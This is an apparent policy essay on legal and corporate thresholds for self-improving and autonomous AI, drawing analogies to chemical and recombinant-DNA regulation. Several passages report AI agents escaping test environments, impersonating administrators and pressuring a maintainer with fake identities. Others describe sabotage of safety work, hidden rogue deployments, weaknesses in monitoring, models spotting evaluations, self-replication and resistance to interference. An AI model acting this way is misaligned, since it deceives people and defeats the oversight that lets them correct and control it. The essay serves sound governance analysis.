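Many customers pay for autonomy. A programming assistant that works for six hours without asking a question is more useful than one that asks every five minutes, and nobody has proposed licensing it just because it can work alone. Most rules combine autonomy with another condition, which in SB 53 is serious crime. Anthropic's 2026 policy addresses systems that can act by themselves when people also rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive assets.

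OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, works similarly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model meets the Critical threshold if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to meet it. OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards for release rather than withholding the model.

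OpenAI has no threshold for autonomous replication, where a model copies itself and keeps running without help. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI puts it in a group of "Research Categories", along with sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). OpenAI thinks the dangers in these areas are poorly understood or the tests inadequate, so it works on better tests and on descriptions of how harm might occur.

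To leave this group and get its own thresholds, a capability must meet five conditions, one of which is that somebody can identify a causal pathway from it to a severe harm. OpenAI requires a plausible pathway before it sets a threshold, whereas the European code lists self-replication as a risk source and then has companies look for pathways. OpenAI's approach avoids arbitrary thresholds, but it also means its firmest commitments do not apply to the capabilities the company understands least.

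### Proposals for a ban

In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would attach a different consequence to each of three properties.

The first is superintelligence, which the bill would ban permanently. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives two definitions from the bill: a system that beats people at most cognitive tasks, and a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), was broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks or could easily be modified to do so.

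The second property is the computation used in training. Developers would have to pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written rules. After that, they would need a charter from the department. Europe's AI Act uses the same threshold for a lighter duty, which is to assess the model. The people who drafted the European code already thought the threshold was becoming too low for that duty.

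The third property is a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill's definition, as quoted by Reason, covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), are the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company. Companies that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

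*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) explains why the bill's sponsors no longer trust voluntary thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or delay development if their models became too capable for their safeguards. The sponsors say that none of the three took meaningful steps to keep these promises, even after each had admitted that its AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems.

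Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would ban AI that people already use. It points to the sponsors' statement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is almost a paraphrase of the first precursor. People could dispute how much acceleration the word "greatly" requires, but a model can also qualify simply by automating research. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That may be true of the pause, but the ban on precursors, read literally, goes much further, because even a small model that plays poker well has some capacity to deceive people.

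The phrase "could lead to" is also a problem because, unlike the American rules on pathogen research, it does not exclude very unlikely results. It also describes only half of a pathway, since the bill links self-improvement to superintelligence, which is another property, and leaves open how superintelligence would hurt anyone. Its sponsors would presumably answer that the danger of a system able to overthrow humanity needs no further explanation. That is reasonable for the second definition of superintelligence, but less obviously true of a system that merely beats people at most cognitive tasks.

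Representative Ro Khanna announced a narrower plan a few days later, the proposed Human Control Over AI Act, which Stan (2026) describes in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside each leading company would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

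Khanna's ban depends on what a model does, whereas the Sanders–Casar ban on precursors depends on what a model is able to do. For example, a hospital might use a very capable model only to correct errors in its billing software. If the model could also automate AI research, the Sanders–Casar ban would make it illegal to possess. Khanna's ban would not affect the hospital, because its model isn't improving itself.

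A ban on conduct is therefore much less likely to cover harmless uses. But it would apply only once the activity had begun, and it needs a definition of self-improvement. For example, if AI agents write all the code for a new model and an engineer approves each change after a quick look, one could call this either a model improving its successor or an engineer using a tool.

Casar has since moved in the same direction, saying in November 2026 that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the next Congress and might win Republican support. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the original bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and, according to Reason, does not define it.

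The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, is milder. It would have the Department of Energy set up a testing programme for advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Crossing that threshold would at first lead to an evaluation rather than a ban.

### Thresholds without a regulator

The idea of limiting self-improvement is older than these bills. In 2024 an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, proposed a "red line" that would bar AI systems from working to improve themselves or other systems unless people explicitly approve the work and take part in it. Unlike most of the other triggers, this one depends on human approval and involvement, not on how capable the model is.

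Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that nobody had said what counts as meaningful approval. They developed two thresholds at a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, governments and campaign groups.

A company crosses the first threshold when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". The test is whether the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Suppose a company completes 100 units of work a month. It would complete 60 without its agents, and 70 if it kept them but laid off half of those employees. It would lose 40 units by giving up the agents and 30 through the layoffs, so it has crossed the threshold.

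No company will run this experiment, so Clymer and colleagues suggest watching other signs, such as how much code the agents write, whether they can do tasks that take people weeks, and how useful the technical staff find them. They think that by the time a company reaches the threshold, it should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, even where agents do the work, and be able to detect agents that misuse its computers, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

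The second threshold has four parts. AI agents must be able to improve themselves or other systems:

- within about a year
- to the point where they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people
- using less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training
- with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills.

Clymer and colleagues want companies, by then, to quickly tell their governments about any catastrophic risks they discover, and to have security that can keep both well-funded attackers and the AI itself from taking the software. They accept that AI systems might never cross this threshold, since nobody knows whether software improvements alone can produce such rapid progress.

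The first threshold is based on a property, whereas the second includes the size of the harm. The second is therefore closer to what people fear, but much harder to measure. A company would have to predict what its agents could achieve by working on themselves for a year, because it could not safely let them try.

Clymer and colleagues treat both thresholds as deadlines for having safeguards ready, and call them "communication tools, not triggers for action". Most of the safeguards they recommend would take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waited until it crossed a threshold to start preparing them would be too late.

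### The triggers compared

The penalties tend to be heaviest where the property is hardest to measure. A company can calculate whether it has used 10^25 operations, and if it has, European rules require it to run tests and file reports. Telling whether a model "could lead to" superintelligence would be much harder, yet the company's staff could go to prison for getting it wrong.

| Rule | Property | Measure and threshold | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
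|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities | Over 10^25 operations in training, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | In force |
| EU code of practice | Autonomy, self-improvement, AI R&D automation and other risk sources | Tiers that each company defines | Write scenarios, model pathways, hold back if the risk is unacceptable | Voluntary |
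| California, SB 53 | Scale of training and size of company | Over 10^26 operations; revenue over $500 million for most duties | Publish a framework, report on internal use and incidents | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Scale of training and size of company | Large frontier developers | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Starts January 2027 |
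| OpenAI, High | AI self-improvement | As useful as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Reduce risks before deployment | GPT-6.2 Astra has reached it |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI self-improvement | Superhuman research scientist, or new generations in a fifth of the 2024 time | Safeguards during development too | Company policy |
| Anthropic, higher threshold of 2025 | Acceleration of AI progress | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | Stronger security | Rewritten in 2026 |
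| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | AI R&D automation | Progress substantially faster than historical rates, or full automation of any AI team at Google | Stronger security | Company policy |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | Scale of training | 10^25 operations or more | Stop until a new department sets rules, then obtain a charter | Bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, precursors | Six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | Any one trait, with no numerical limit | Do not develop, possess, fund or deploy | Bill |
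| Human Control Over AI Act | Recursive self-improvement, or changing its own controls | Any such activity | Stop until safeguards exist and an agency approves | Planned bill |
| Scientists' red line, 2024 | Self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Any such activity | Do not allow it | Proposal |
| Clymer and colleagues, first threshold | AI R&D automation | Losing the agents would cost more than losing half the technical staff | Understand safety-critical details, detect misuse of computers | Proposal |
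| Clymer and colleagues, second threshold | Rapid self-improvement | Catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with limited computation and help | Tell the government about risks, prevent theft and escape | Proposal |

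## Can triggers based on self-improvement or autonomy be justified?

Researchers have already suggested several ways that self-improving or autonomous AI systems could cause a disaster, whereas in 1930 nobody had suggested any way that CFCs could damage the atmosphere. The early steps of some of these paths to disaster have happened, but the later steps, in which a small incident grows into large and lasting harm, are still guesses. The problem is therefore mostly uncertainty about these paths, although there may also be dangers that nobody has thought of.

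### Four proposed pathways

Clymer and colleagues based their two thresholds for automated AI research on four pathways to harm:

- Agents sabotage safety work. An agent with goals that its developer never intended might hide them by falsifying a safety experiment, planting material in the data that trains the next model, or failing to report another model's bad behaviour.
- Agents use the company's computers without permission. They might run research that nobody approved, such as looking for ways past the company's monitoring, or tamper with servers so that staff can't see what is running.
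- Capabilities improve faster than safeguards. Developers don't have time to test new protections, and governments learn about a dangerous ability too late to prepare for it.
- Dangerous AI spreads. Thieves steal a model, or a model copies itself to outside computers, and the copy then goes on improving where nobody supervises it.

Some parts of these pathways have much better support than others:

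| Pathway | Observed | Inferred | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Agents have deceived people and got around restrictions | Agents could do the same to safety work | Agents would do it persistently to protect their own goals |
| Unauthorised use | Agents have acted outside the limits set for them | Agents could start a small hidden operation inside a company | The operation would survive and grow into a catastrophe |
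| Outpaced safeguards | The public has learned of some incidents months late | Faster progress leaves less time to respond | Years of progress arrive within months |
| Spread | Models have copied themselves in experiments | A capable thief could steal a model | The copy would improve until it was catastrophic |

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two publicly available models software tools and asked them to replicate. One model produced a working copy of itself in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The models were copied on computers they could already use, so the result is only weak evidence that a model could escape from a well-defended company.

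Most of the conjectures in the last column become much more worrying if AI can improve itself very quickly. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways this might happen, both of which they call "speculative hypotheses". AI systems could discover better algorithms, which would make them better at discovering algorithms, or they could generate training data that makes them better at generating training data.

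Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how fast the remaining discoveries get harder, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose AI researchers take 12 months to double the efficiency of AI software. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the next two take 6 months and 3 months, and the total never exceeds 24 months however many doublings there are. Some other limit, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop the process. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the one before, the next two take 15 months and about 19 months, and progress slows down. AI is improving AI in both cases, but only the first would be an "intelligence explosion".

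### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress over the previous 19 months. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the research group Epoch AI's index that combines many benchmark results into one score.

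The estimates vary a good deal, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*:

| Source of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
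| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Informal staff polls about their own work | About 12 times |

The 95% interval in the main analysis covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not about which models to include, so it makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

Staff can work 12 times faster while the company only doubles its pace. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which engineers spend 55 writing code and 45 waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the project takes about 50 days. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 45 days. To speed it up much further, AI would have to shorten the waiting and help with the decisions. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that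 METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life".

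Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the assessment as commissioned by Anthropic, but METR took no payment. It received only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

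The redactions matter because the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report for August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company added that the true speedup could plausibly be more than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they may already have crossed its early warning threshold.

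Anthropic has also published a different measure, the share of its AI research that AI leads, which rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to about 26% by August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from a month of work records, messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Its model Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the automation from 0 to 5. At level 4, which counts as "AI-led", the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. No category reached level 5, full autonomy.

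A rise from 1% to 26% in half a year is striking, even allowing for possible bias in Claude's grading of its own work. But the figure measures who does the work, not how fast models improve, and the quarter that AI leads might be the least important part.

Better measurements are becoming harder to get. METR used to run trials that randomly assigned whether software developers could use AI for a task. By February 2026, METR (2026) found that this method was breaking down because developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In one METR survey, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's tests of the models themselves are also running into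 problems.

### What have the incidents shown?

By September 2026, the technology writer Glyn Moody (2026) had counted three major cases in which AI agents got out of closed test environments and took unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites. In one of them, OpenAI's agents took over somebody else's wiki to coordinate their work, and some posed as its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before telling the public. During a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, an Anthropic model used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm from that test.

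These cases show that agents can break rules, deceive people and act together in ways their developers did not intend. They are much weaker evidence of hidden long-term goals. OpenAI's agents, for example, were using the wiki to solve tasks that people had given them. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person and obscures other issues. This is a fair point about language, but an agent that breaks rules to finish a task could still disable something important.

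The evidence on hidden activity inside companies is more indirect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge, but it did not report finding one. Later, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems.

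None of this is evidence that a small unauthorised operation would grow into a catastrophe. For that to happen, the agents would have to avoid detection for a long time, obtain enough computing power, and do something people could not undo.

### Reasons to act before the pathway is clear

Persistence increases the damage a chemical can do, whatever kind of damage that is. Rapid self-improvement would similarly increase the damage AI can do, by giving people less time to respond. If a government needs a year to prepare safeguards for a newly discovered capability, models will advance by one year in that time at the old pace. They will advance by the equivalent of about two years at METR's estimate of Anthropic's current pace, and five years at OpenAI's "Critical" rate. The calculation is the same for cyberattacks, weapons and dangers nobody has yet considered.

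Some of the harm could also be permanent. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall a copy from an unknown server, or from the thousands of people who have downloaded it. At the extreme, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, warns that superintelligent systems could irreversibly escape human control. The paper, which has authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and universities, adds that it may be too late to act once an intelligence explosion begins.

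Waiting for proof is also a problem. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues consider AI systems that plan over long periods to maximise a reward. A sufficiently capable one might do better by preventing people from interfering with its reward. It would also have a reason to behave well during a test, since its developers would shut it down if it behaved badly. If it recognised the test, the result would be uninformative, and if it didn't, the test could be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to stop developers from building such systems at all.

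This resembles the problem with pathogens, where researchers may have to make a dangerous virus to find out how dangerous it is. But the argument applies only to systems that plan well enough to fool the people testing them. It supports stopping before tests become useless, but not giving up on tests now, because they still catch a lot of bad behaviour in current models, as the incident in Britain shows. Stopping in time is hard to arrange because nobody knows when tests will become useless.

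The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence were among those who signed a joint statement reprinted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If they are right about the pressure, companies will be least likely to keep to a voluntary threshold when it is most needed, which is a reason to have a law.

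### Regulating by degree of autonomy

Autonomy could trigger duties separately from self-improvement. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), Takayuki Osogami argues that training computation is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are, because much of their ability comes from computation they do while running. He proposes looking instead at the sequences of actions agents take without human involvement.

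This would be easier to measure than a hidden goal, because a company can record every action and approval. But the length of a sequence is a crude guide to its danger. An agent might take 5,000 steps to tidy a photo collection and only one to delete a hospital's records. Regulators would also have to consider what the agent can access.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes the strictest rules for systems that are highly autonomous, very general and highly intelligent, and lighter rules for systems that lack at least one of these properties. A self-driving car would not count as general, and a chatbot that only answers questions would not count as very autonomous. He also wants to limit the computation available to train and run the most powerful systems.

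Aguirre's approach leaves most useful products alone. It singles out the combination of three properties on the plausible grounds that people can more easily control a system that lacks one of them. Its weakness is that a customer can add autonomy later, for example by connecting a chatbot to a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries that step out.

### Reasons to hold back

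Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, thinks people have read too much into Anthropic's 26%. He argues that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, and that automating tasks is not the same as automating the whole research process. Even automating the whole process, in his view, might not lead to faster progress, recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

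METR's assessment partly addresses this, because it measured the models' capabilities as well as how busy the researchers were, and found that progress had probably accelerated. But Narayanan's distinction between faster progress and an explosion still applies, since a company could double its pace once and then continue at that new pace.

Salvaggio doubts that benchmark scores are a good guide to the abilities needed for self-improvement. Developers train models heavily on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and benchmarks tend to contain the same kind of problem. He describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' attempts. The agents were good at the engineering but bad at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising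 when to start again.

He also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. If a model writes training code, a second model checks it, and engineers decide what counts as better, no single thing is improving itself. Each automated loop replaces a human judgement with a measurable signal, and it works only as well as that signal.

This is a problem for anyone drafting a law, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger. A group of models could speed up research without having a "self", and a government would have just as little time to react. An AI that doesn't choose every hypothesis could still cause trouble by sabotaging code that a person had asked it to write. Newer models have come out since the experiment, and supporters of triggers worry mainly about what future models will be able to do.

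Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They expect companies and governments to adopt AI gradually, and think drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be normal in this sense. Limiting advanced AI to a few licensed companies, for example, would concentrate power. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand accidents and misuse from many sources.

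Supporters of triggers can accept most of this. Better computer security and emergency planning would help whether or not AI starts to improve itself rapidly. But resilience takes years to build, and a sudden acceleration would not leave that much time. Narayanan himself concedes that a closed loop, in which AI builds its successors with no human involvement, is arguably a more important and tractable target for regulation than computation, superintelligence or harm. He thinks people can stay in control while they are involved at enough points in the process, and that a closed loop could end this.

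Other critics worry that speculative risks distract from harms that are already happening, such as fraud, biased decisions and fake sexual images. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. This is encouraging, but the study only measured public opinion. A regulator with 50 staff can't assign all of them to both problems, so the objection still has some force against rules that need a lot of expert attention.

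People would also give up large benefits. GovAI's paper, which argues for much stronger oversight, expects rapid self-improvement to bring forward breakthroughs in science and industry as well as risks. A pause might delay a cancer drug by two years, for example. A supporter of a narrow trigger can reply that scientists could still use existing models to look for the drug. This reply can justify limiting the use of AI to build AI, but not banning every model capable of it, because such a ban would take away some of the models those scientists use.

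### Where the comparison with other hazards breaks down

Chemists can expect a half-life measured in the laboratory to be much the same next year under the same conditions, but an AI model's abilities depend heavily on what people attach to it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompts and software tools, and found that most improved benchmark results by as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

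Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, well below the European threshold of 10^25. If new tools improve its performance as much as a fivefold increase in training operations would, the model now performs like one trained with 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold, though its operation count hasn't changed. A test done before the tools existed would have underestimated the model, so testers need to repeat the test when the tools improve.

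A chemical also breaks down at the same rate whether or not anyone is testing it, whereas a model may recognise a test and act differently. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that, given one record of a test and one of ordinary use, the best model could tell which was which about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Good behaviour in a test is less convincing if the model can recognise the test, although recognising it doesn't prove that the model will act differently.

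A test can also become too easy to be useful. In early 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the survey did not adequately support Anthropic's claim about the risk, and criticised the survey's size and how the company framed its questions.

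Defining the property is harder too. Suppose an agent fixes a slow program that loads data, which makes the company's next training run 5% cheaper. An engineer would call this routine maintenance, but it is also AI helping to improve AI. A rule that covers it will also cover a great deal of ordinary software work, while one limited to major breakthroughs may miss many small changes that together amount to a breakthrough. The closest parallel in chemistry is the 59-day substance that narrowly escapes a 60-day limit, but there the unit of measurement is not in dispute.

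The case for regulating persistent chemicals also relied on experience with similar chemicals and some general knowledge of what organic molecules do in cells. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that improve themselves without people, because no such systems have existed. The evidence from current agents is useful, but people were still directing those agents, at least partly.

AI is in one respect easier to manage than CFCs were. Until a company releases a model or loses control of it, engineers can watch what it does, limit its access and turn it off. No one could do this with CFCs once people had started spraying them. This control also lets researchers learn a good deal during a delay, by trying to get past the monitoring or by testing agents with fewer permissions. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger for AI than it was for CFCs in 1930, as long as companies use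 the time to do this work.

### Which duties can the evidence support?

A duty to report is the easiest to justify. AI already does a substantial share of research at a leading company and has probably made it faster, but outsiders know this mainly because the company chose to give them access. GovAI researchers want companies to report how much of their research is automated, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. A government could receive the details in confidence, as chemical regulators do with trade secrets, which would address Anthropic's reason for the redactions. If the trigger covers too many companies, the harmless ones lose some time on paperwork.

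The evidence also supports compulsory testing and monitoring of agents inside companies. Agents have already broken rules in practice, and outside testers have found weaknesses in a leading company's monitoring. The tests should focus on whether the safeguards work, because it is much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They should begin before a company gives agents wide access to its systems, not just before public release.

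Pausing is harder to justify. An estimate of 1.9 times is too weak a basis for automatically stopping all advanced AI development when other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A pause for one company is easier to defend if its agents have evaded monitoring and it can't explain how, because regulators would know what the company had to fix before it could resume. It would be sensible for governments to legislate now for the power to order wider pauses, because passing a law can take longer than the acceleration they are worried about.

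The evidence doesn't support a ban on every model that can automate AI research. Such a ban would take useful products away from people who have no intention of building AI, to prevent harms that are still conjectural. A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement is more reasonable. OpenAI, in a post that Narayanan quotes, says that this is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. Like a ban on mirror bacteria, this ban would sacrifice little at first, because nobody yet does what it prohibits, but it would sacrifice more as the technology got closer.

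Such a ban would have to specify which decisions need a person. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and its automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Nobody could review every step, and a law that required human approval for each one would probably lead people to approve them without checking. It would be more practical to require human approval for a few important actions, such as starting a large training run, changing the monitoring system or giving a new model access to the company's computers.

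## How can a trigger be revised as the pathway becomes clear?

A law passed now to limit self-improving AI would rest partly on guesses, and researchers may confirm or refute some of them within a few years. Legislators can decide in advance who may change the trigger and what evidence should count. US health officials had no such plan when they began to regulate recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but they still loosened the rules as they learned more.

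### The rules for recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. They had no evidence that this could happen, but Berg could not rule it out, so he postponed the experiment.

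In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments until an international conference could assess the dangers. The pause covered work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Many scientists protested, but all observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

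About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with some lawyers and journalists. They decided that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded, which combined two kinds of containment:

- **Physical containment** had four levels. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with careful habits, and P4 was a sealed one with airlocks. In a P3 laboratory, which universities could more easily afford, access was limited and researchers worked in safety cabinets behind a curtain of flowing air.
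- **Biological containment** had three levels and relied on weak bacteria. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. EK2 strains had to be so feeble that no more than one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 strains also had to pass tests in animals or people.

If someone spilled a billion EK2 bacteria, about ten at most should survive.

The technique itself triggered the guidelines, and the level of containment depended mainly on where the DNA came from. Random fragments of plant DNA needed P2 and EK1. Fragments from monkeys or apes needed either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3, because they seemed more likely to contain viruses that infect people. Nobody had observed this danger, so NIH used kinship with humans as a proxy for it.

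Most research could continue under containment, so evidence accumulated. Laboratories had grown K-12 for decades, and people who swallowed it usually got rid of it within days. In 1977 biologists discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, which made it unlikely that a random piece of animal DNA would produce a working protein in *E. coli*. NIH scientists also tested Berg's original worry directly. In a P4 laboratory, they put DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli*. Tiny doses of polyoma infect mice, but mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected.

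The polyoma experiment tested only one pathway with one virus, so it could not rule out an effect that nobody had imagined. The evidence that K-12 survives poorly outside the laboratory was more useful for assessing unknown pathways, because it made every pathway that depends on the bacteria spreading less likely.

In December 1978, NIH exempted some experiments and lowered the containment required for many others. After further changes, most work needed only ordinary precautions by the early 1980s. The first relaxation could have come sooner, but the 1976 guidelines contained no clear procedure for revision, so proposing a change could look like breaching a fixed code. Even so, the guidelines probably set the research back by no more than two or three years.

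### Should scientists have judged their own work?

The director of NIH made these decisions with advice from a committee that at first consisted mainly of scientists. NIH also paid for the experiments. Critics objected that people who wanted to do the research were choosing its rules. Some of those people also had money at stake. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Critics also objected that the organisers of Asilomar had left deliberate misuse off the agenda.

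In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) see the first NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves effectively. The outcome was good, but a group with a conflict of interest can also reach the right answer by luck.

Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, provide a better reply to the critics. The mayor wanted to stop the research at Harvard and warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend their P3 work while a review board of eight citizens studied it. In February 1977 the city council allowed the research under standards only slightly stricter than NIH's, Time reported. People with no stake in the experiments had therefore reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, but they did so before the polyoma results, so their decision supports the original guidelines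 more than the later relaxation. In 1978 the US health secretary enlarged NIH's advisory committee and added more members from outside science.

### A rule that could not bend

The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. A similar clause has applied to colourings since 1960. Neither clause takes account of the dose or of how the cancer develops. This made some sense at the time, because scientists did not know how to identify a safe dose of a carcinogen.

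Congress chose the cancer warning on saccharin over the ban that the clause required. After Canadian researchers reported the bladder tumours in rats, the FDA proposed a ban, but consumers protested because saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market. Congress postponed the ban for 18 months, required the label instead, and kept renewing the postponement. Researchers eventually traced the tumours to crystals that form in the urine of rats on very large doses. The crystals injure the bladder lining, and the cells that grow back can turn cancerous. Human urine has a different composition, so people don't develop the crystals. Congress dropped the warning in 2000.

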